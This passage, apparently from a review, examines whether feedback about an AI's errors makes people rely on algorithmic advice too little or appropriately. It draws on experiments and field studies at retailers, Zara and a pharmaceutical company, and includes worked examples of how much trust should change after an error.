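Not all studies find that people hold algorithms to a harsher standard. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, compared advice from algorithms and from people, using the weight of advice, and found that people used the algorithms' advice more. They suggest that earlier signs of algorithm aversion may reflect a general reluctance to take advice from anyone. This fits Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that people were more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves. But a general reluctance to take advice doesn't explain why watching the model still made people less willing to bet on it when the alternative was a stranger.

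The two sets of results are compatible if people expect a lot from algorithms until they see them fail. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments did have more confidence in the model than in the human before they saw the model perform.

More feedback may then reduce people's aversion to the advice. Filiz and colleagues (2021) found that aversion shrank when people repeated a task and kept getting feedback. Dietvorst and colleagues couldn't have seen this, because each participant placed one bet and learned no outcomes afterwards. Participants also had to bet on all of the advice or none of it, whereas most users of AI advice can take some recommendations and reject others. Two studies randomised feedback on advice that people could accept or reject case by case (Ahn and colleagues; Wiczorek and Meyer), and in both, feedback made people rely on the aid more. Fogliato and colleagues'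 participants relied less on a model after feedback, but that model was probably right only about half the time on the hard cases.

The chatbot experiments are harder to interpret. In Jones and colleagues' last experiment, a mixed record reduced the chatbot's persuasiveness far more than the human advisers', which looks like a harsher penalty. But the chatbot with the mixed record was still slightly more persuasive than the humans with the perfect one.

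In *Human Trust in AI*, Irlenbusch (2026) surveys economic experiments from 2020 to 2026 and concludes that they support neither a general aversion to algorithms nor a general preference for them. He adds that some resistance to AI may rest on principles such as dignity or wanting to decide for oneself. There is no reason to expect feedback about accuracy to change that kind of resistance.

### Telling an overcorrection from a lesson

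Relying on an AI less after an error can be sensible, so a fall in adherence shows overcorrection only if it is larger than the evidence justified. The loan officer who thought the AI was right 80% of the time, and was as sure of this as if she had seen ten past cases, should lower her estimate to 73% after one error. If she is right 70% of the time on her own and can't tell which recommendations are wrong, she should still follow the AI exactly as before, because it is still more accurate than she is. A second error in a row would lower her estimate to 67%, and she would then be right to prefer her own judgement until the AI's record improved.

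So it can be right for her to rely on the AI as much as before after one error and to stop relying on it after the next, and the change in her reliance needn't resemble the change in her trust. If she reacts to the first error by siding with the AI in only half of their disagreements, she has overcorrected. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and its errors are unrelated to hers. In 100 cases, they will disagree on 38, and the AI will be right on 24 of those. If she sides with it in a random half of the disagreements, she rejects 7 wrong recommendations and 12 right ones, so her accuracy is 75% instead of the 80% she would get by always following the AI.

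It also helps to ask how she would have reacted to the same error from a human colleague. The comparison is fair only if she trusted the colleague as much beforehand and was equally sure of that trust, since an error by a trusted adviser is more surprising. Even then, she could reasonably react differently, because a colleague might learn from the mistake, while a program may repeat it until someone updates it. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. But a colleague can learn from a mistake only if he finds out about it, and many people never do.

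The last check is whether her trust recovers over the next cases. By the counting rule, four correct recommendations make up for one error by an AI that she thinks is right 80% of the time. If she is still avoiding it after 20 correct recommendations, the error has had too much influence. This check fails if she stops looking at the advice, because then she won't see the successes that should change her mind (the hot stove effect). A system could avoid this by recording its recommendations even when she ignores them and later showing her whether they were correct.

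Each check should measure responses to right and wrong advice separately. If a person now rejects more wrong recommendations and hardly any more right ones, she has learned something about the AI's errors, even if she follows its advice much less often overall.

By the first check, the people in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments who saw the model outperform them had no reason to trust themselves over the model. Those who saw only the model's forecasts had a better excuse for trusting themselves, because they couldn't know that their own forecasts would be worse.

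### A warning that put people off right answers too

Even accurate information about an AI's weaknesses can make people overcorrect. In two online experiments, people decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, first alone and then with an AI's answer and its stated confidence. People alone were right about 65% of the time, and the AI was right 70% of the time. The AI's average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group, so it was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident.

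Everyone practised on 10 photographs and then judged 30 more without feedback. In the first experiment, participants got no feedback during practice either. In the second, the researchers told participants which of the three kinds of AI they had and what that meant. They also told them whether each practice answer was right and gave them accuracy scores at the end of practice.

People warned about the overconfident AI followed wrong advice less often than people who weren't warned (p = .006), but their rate of rejecting correct advice rose from 73% to 80% (p = .003). The AI improved their accuracy by 8 percentage points, which was not significantly different from the improvement without the warning (p = .62).

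The direction of these changes is clearer than their size. The 80% can't be the simple share of right recommendations that people rejected, because the same group's rate of following wrong advice was 32%. People who accepted 20% of right advice and 32% of wrong advice would have gained almost nothing from the AI. The changes also come from comparing two separate experiments, whose participants may have differed in other ways.

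The study also can't show whether outcome feedback or a warning about the AI's confidence put people off the AI's advice. The warning was the main difference between conditions, and outcomes appeared only during practice, alongside the warning.

The underconfident AI's users had even less reason to reject its advice. Their warning gave the example of an AI that claims to be 70% sure and is right 90% of the time, which if anything is a reason to follow it more. Yet in the second experiment, their adoption rate was 45%, compared with 59% for the well-calibrated AI and 46% for the overconfident one, although all three were equally accurate. People in both miscalibrated groups also trusted the AI's answers less than the well-calibrated group did, so they seem to have taken its poorly calibrated confidence as a sign that its answers were less reliable.

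Correcting an AI's confidence scores may therefore work better than warning people about them. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, 184 people solved logic puzzles with an AI, and well-calibrated confidence scores raised their accuracy by 20%.

### Showing errors without driving people away

Dietvorst and colleagues observe that people will be much more willing to use algorithms whose errors they don't see. But hiding errors would protect people's reliance on a bad AI as much as on a good one. The alternative is to show errors so that people don't give them too much or too little weight.

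One way to keep people from rejecting good advice is to show successes along with errors. People who hear only about failures, as the bail judges did after arrests for violent crimes, can't tell how common failures are. But Dietvorst and colleagues' participants saw both good and bad forecasts and still turned away from the model. On an unpredictable task there may also be few successes to show. Only 18% of the model's forecasts of MBA students came within five percentiles of the actual result. It might help more to show each error next to the best available method's usual error. Users have less reason to give up on a model that was off by 20 percentiles if they know that even the best method is off by about 22 on average. Dietvorst and colleagues didn't test this.

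Showing people their own errors has had disappointing results. In the first experiment, people who saw both their own forecasts and the model's estimated that 37% of the model's forecasts were within five percentiles, compared with 28% among those who saw only the model's. This difference was not significant, and seeing both did not make people willing to bet on the model. They saw results one at a time and had to work out for themselves who was doing better. But Altintas and colleagues' participants did not use advice significantly more even when they saw running totals of both sides' earnings.

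Whether people reject good advice also depends on what counts as an error. In Dietvorst and colleagues' second experiment, all 206 participants saw both forecasters perform and knew in advance how they would be paid. Those paid for any forecast within 20 percentiles were less likely to bet on the model than those paid according to their average error (p = .003). They had about as much confidence in the model as the other participants did, but more in themselves (3.2 against 2.7 out of 5). A lenient standard lets people count many of their own poor forecasts as successes.

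If people have diminishing sensitivity to error, the best standard depends on the task. With the MBA students, a count of near-perfect forecasts would favour the model, 18% to 14%. In the bakery, it would favour the manager, who is exactly right on half of the days, while the model never is. A running total of wasted or missing loaves would make a better case for the model there.

The most promising way to keep people from rejecting good advice is to let them adjust it. In Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, participants were considerably more likely to choose an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. How much they could change the forecasts hardly mattered to them. Those who could make changes were also more satisfied with the process, more likely to think the algorithm was better than they were, and more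 likely to choose an algorithm for later forecasts. The paper doesn't show that people's adjustments improved the forecasts, so participants may have performed better simply because more of them used the algorithm, which forecast better than they did.

Tight limits on adjustments make the method fairly safe. Someone who can move each forecast by at most two percentiles can add at most two percentiles to the average error. In the first MBA experiment, the model's average error was about 4.5 percentiles smaller than the participants' own, so even the worst possible adjustments would have left its forecasts more accurate on average than theirs.

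It is less clear why such a small amount of control makes a difference. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that people want to contribute something of their own, which would explain it. If they are right, the method will be hard to transfer to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to order a biopsy, because any change to the advice is a complete override.

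## Does feedback change reliance at work, and does the change last?

Participants in online experiments usually leave within minutes of their last feedback message, whereas employees may use the same recommendation system for years, have information that the system lacks, and earn a bonus that depends on the results. The most detailed evidence on employees comes from retail and sales forecasting, where companies record both the recommendation and what the employee did with it.

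### Merchants who kept products the algorithm wanted to remove

An American car-parts retailer gave the merchants who chose its stores' stock an algorithm that flagged underperforming products for removal. The merchants rejected more than half of its choices, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). A merchant who keeps a product can see how it sells, but not what the store would have earned without it.

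Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, compared profits with and without merchants' overrides of an algorithm. For 12 months, the retailer followed the overrides in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random. The overrides reduced profit by 5.77% overall but raised it by more than 23% for new products whose sales were still growing. An algorithm has little sales history for a new part, while merchants could ask suppliers how it was selling.

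Merchants would need these results to learn when to override, but George Mason University's account doesn't mention anyone showing them to the merchants. Showing them only the overall figure could have done harm, because merchants who responded by overriding less for all products would have lost their advantage on new ones.

A later experiment at a spare-parts chain points the other way. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*) let merchants change the forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm, and profit rose by 4.92% compared with full automation. They also found that more accurate forecasts don't necessarily bring more profit, so feedback on accuracy could mislead merchants. Giving each merchant separate feedback on new products would be hard, because their web appendix lists only 521 growing products among 17,476, or about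 29 for each of the 18 merchants.

### What Zara showed its price managers

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied a change in the information shown to managers at the fashion chain Zara. One manager per country sets the markdowns during end-of-season sales, usually once a week. Zara introduced a system that recommended the prices expected to bring in the most revenue. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, it had increased clearance revenue by 5.8%. Managers' bonuses depended on revenue, so the company expected them to follow the system's recommendations.

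In the winter 2010 sales, managers of countries where Zara owned the stores followed 61.0% of the system's price recommendations, and managers at franchise companies followed 46.4%. At least half of the recommendations were to leave a price alone, while the typical manager cut it by about 20%. Managers had long cut prices when stock seemed likely to outlast the sale, and they seem to have kept doing so. For each extra week that stock was expected to last, they were about 0.9 percentage points more likely to override the system.

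In summer 2011, Zara began showing managers their revenue so far as a share of what the initial stock would have earned at full price. This had no significant effect on how often they followed the system. In summer 2012, Zara also began showing them their own figure for the same week a year earlier. Adherence among franchise managers then rose by about 9.5 points relative to managers of Zara's own stores. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca think the first figure meant little to managers until they had something to compare it with.

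The comparison wasn't randomised. Zara changed everyone's display at the same time, so the 9.5 points is the difference between two groups' responses, and it would include the effect of anything else that affected only franchises in 2012. The own-store managers had helped design the display, which may be another reason the groups responded differently.

The effect varied among franchise managers. Adherence rose by 15.3 points among the quarter who had followed the system least and fell by 4.7 points among the quarter who had followed it most. Some of this difference is probably chance, because people at either extreme tend to move back towards the average. The top quarter's adherence had also fallen after the first change, by 16.1 points, although that change had no detectable effect on average.

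Managers may not have learned anything about the advice itself. A manager who sees that revenue is below last year's can't tell whether their overrides, the weather or an unpopular collection caused the drop. The display may instead have shifted managers' attention from unsold stock to revenue, which was Zara's aim. Revenue improved between winter 2010 and winter 2013 as adherence rose, but no group kept the old display, so it is unclear how much the new one contributed.

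### Forecasters who see every result

Sales forecasting should be one of the easiest places to learn when to override a program's advice. A statistical program makes a forecast, a manager can change it, and a month later the company can compare both forecasts with actual sales, whatever the manager decided.

Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin (2016), in *Do ‘big losses’ in judgmental adjustments to statistical forecasts affect experts’ behaviour?*, used two years of such records from a pharmaceutical company. They measured each change by how much of the program's error it removed:

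β = (manager's forecast − statistical forecast) ÷ (actual sales − statistical forecast)

Suppose the program forecasts 100 packs and the company sells 110. A manager who raises the forecast to 105 has a β of 0.5 and halves the error. One who raises it to 135 has a β of 3.5 and is off by 25 packs instead of 10. Petropoulos and colleagues call a result a "big loss" when β is below −1 or above 3, which means the manager's error is more than twice the program's.

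Of more than 18,000 adjustments, 49% improved the forecast and 25.4% ended in a big loss. The table compares what managers did in the month after a big loss with what they did after any other result. The first two rows come from the paper's counts.

| | After a big loss | After any other result |
|---|---|---|
| Made a very large adjustment (among the largest quarter) | 30% | 23% |
| Had another big loss | 33% | 23% |
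| Average error compared with the program's | 14.2% larger | 1.7% smaller |

Managers also tended to repeat the direction of their mistakes. For example, those who had forecast too high often adjusted the next forecast upward as well. People in the algorithm aversion experiments lost confidence in a model after seeing its errors, but these managers don't seem to have lost confidence in their own overrides. Petropoulos and colleagues considered several explanations, including a wish to avoid running out of medicines, and concluded that managers probably kept acting on unreliable information.

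The losses may not have changed the managers' behaviour, though. Because β divides by the program's error, an ordinary adjustment can count as a big loss when the program's forecast is nearly right. This could happen month after month on a product that the program usually forecasts well. A manager who habitually makes large changes would also have repeated losses. Telling a reaction from a habit would require comparing the same manager's adjustments to the same product before and after a loss.

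The proposed remedies are also untested on people. Petropoulos and colleagues calculated that blocking adjustments after a big loss would have turned the managers' overall result from 2.1% worse than the program to 1.1% better. Averaging the two forecasts in those months would have made it 1.9% better. They estimated the benefit of advising managers not to intervene by assuming that half of the adjustments would stop.

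In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically helped for only just over half of products. Raising a forecast was more likely to make it worse, while lowering it typically helped, especially when the change was large. Managers would learn more from feedback that scores the two directions separately than from a single total, because they know which way they are about to move a forecast.

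### One session about their own adjustments

The same pharmaceutical company later gave its managers this more detailed kind of feedback. Legerstee and Franses (2011), in *Do experts' SKU forecasts improve after feedback?*, followed 21 managers in 21 countries. (An SKU is a single product in a company's inventory.) For a year, the managers had received the program's forecasts and seen actual sales, yet had still changed more than 99% of the forecasts. Around September 2007, they attended a presentation at headquarters on how they adjusted the forecasts, how accurate they were, and how the program worked.

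Over the next three months, the share of forecasts the managers left alone rose from under 0.3% to 1.6%. Upward changes fell from 57.1% to 53.6% of forecasts, and the average change became smaller relative to the forecast. The managers' average error exceeded the program's by 1.8% of sales before the session and by 0.2% afterwards, but this improvement was not significant. The improvement on a second measure, based on the number of packs, was close to significant (p = .066). Legerstee and Franses conclude that accuracy "improved substantially", which is more than these figures support.

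The study had no comparison group of managers who missed the session, and it compared October to December with a whole year, so seasonal differences could account for some of the change. The session also combined feedback with training. The result is still some evidence that a summary of people's habits can prompt a change that a year of monthly outcomes had not. The managers still changed over 98% of the forecasts, so the session had little effect on how often they made changes, where there was the most room for improvement.

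### Clinicians who have used AI before

The evidence for medicine is more indirect. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 American clinicians written cases of hospital patients with breathing failure and asked how they would treat them. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, a chronic lung disease or any combination of these. Clinicians judged three cases alone and six with an AI. One group saw all the AI's predictions. In the other group, a message that the model "defers to you" replaced its wrong predictions and a few right ones.

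The main results cover only the conditions on which the AI was wrong or, in a few cases, withheld a correct prediction. Clinicians working alone treated 62% of these correctly, compared with 50% when they saw the AI's predictions and 55% when the AI deferred. The paper describes no feedback on individual cases, but it compares the 78 clinicians who said they had used a clinical decision support tool at work with the 181 who had not.

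| Change from working alone, in percentage points | Had used a tool | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI showed its predictions | −9 | −12 |
| Accuracy when the AI deferred | 0 | −9 |
| Missed treatments when the AI deferred | +2 | +13 |

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that experienced clinicians may understand an AI's weaknesses better. However, they ran no significance tests on these subgroups, and the experienced clinicians were also more likely to be physicians, male and older. They also did not ask whether clinicians had ever learned when their earlier tools were wrong, so years of use may have involved little feedback.

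Even if experience caused the difference, that difference would not show that experienced clinicians rely on AI more appropriately. Almost all of the predictions in this analysis were wrong, so a clinician who ignored every prediction would do well. Testing whether clinicians can tell right advice from wrong requires comparing how often each group accepted right advice. Experience also gave little protection, since experienced clinicians still lost nine points when they saw wrong predictions.

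All 20 doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's study learned the right answer after every case, so we can't tell what effect this feedback had. An experiment that randomly chose which clinicians learned the answers could help measure that effect.

### After the feedback stops

Feedback can change people's behavior while it continues without having a lasting effect. The higher adherence at Zara spans four sales campaigns, from summer 2012 to winter 2013, but Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca don't describe Zara ever removing the display, so their study can't show whether the effect would last without it. The table shows studies that measured reliance after some form of feedback had ended.

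| Study | Feedback | How long the researchers measured afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues | Outcomes of 15 cases | Next 15 cases | Less reliance than without feedback |
| Rechkemmer and Yin | A model's score on 20 cases | Next 20 cases | More reliance after a high score than a low one |
| Wiczorek and Meyer | Right answers during training | Next 200 decisions | Less use of the aid than with continued feedback |
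| Legerstee and Franses | One session on adjustments and accuracy | Three months | Slightly fewer and relatively smaller adjustments |

Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment comes closest to testing what happens when feedback stops, because some students kept seeing the right answers after training and others didn't. But the gap between the groups may have arisen because the students without answers lost what they had learned in training, or because the others went on learning. Telling these apart would have required tracking each group's use of the aid over the 200 decisions.

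Only Legerstee and Franses's study measured the effect over months, and its managers still saw sales figures every month after the summary stopped. The researchers also pooled the three months, so it's unclear whether the managers were already going back to their old habits by December. They couldn't continue the study because another company bought the firm in 2008 and many of the managers left. None of the four studies in the table measured people's reliance again after days or weeks without feedback.

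### After the AI changes

An update can make what people have learned about an AI out of date. Rechkemmer and Yin's participants had outdated information without knowing it, because they saw the model's early score but none of its later results. Holland and Neyedli's participants saw each new answer as their aid gradually improved or got worse, but their trust didn't change to match. Neither pair of researchers told participants that the AI had changed, as a company might when it releases a new version.

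Petropoulos and colleagues explain that the pharmaceutical company's software chose a statistical method for each product and might choose a different one as new sales came in. So a manager who had learned not to trust the software on a certain medicine might have been judging it by a method it no longer used. The researchers didn't separately examine the months after such a change.

In principle, people should hold their beliefs about an AI model less firmly after it is updated. If the bank replaces the loan officer's model, her estimate of the old model's accuracy may still be her best guess for the new one, but her past cases are weaker evidence about it. Each new outcome should therefore change her estimate more than before.

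A running score can hide the change from her. If the old model was right on 320 of 400 loans and the new one is right on 30 of its first 50, the combined score is still 78%. If the bank restarts the count, she will see 60%, but because the sample is only 50 loans, the new model's true accuracy could be from about 46% to 72%.
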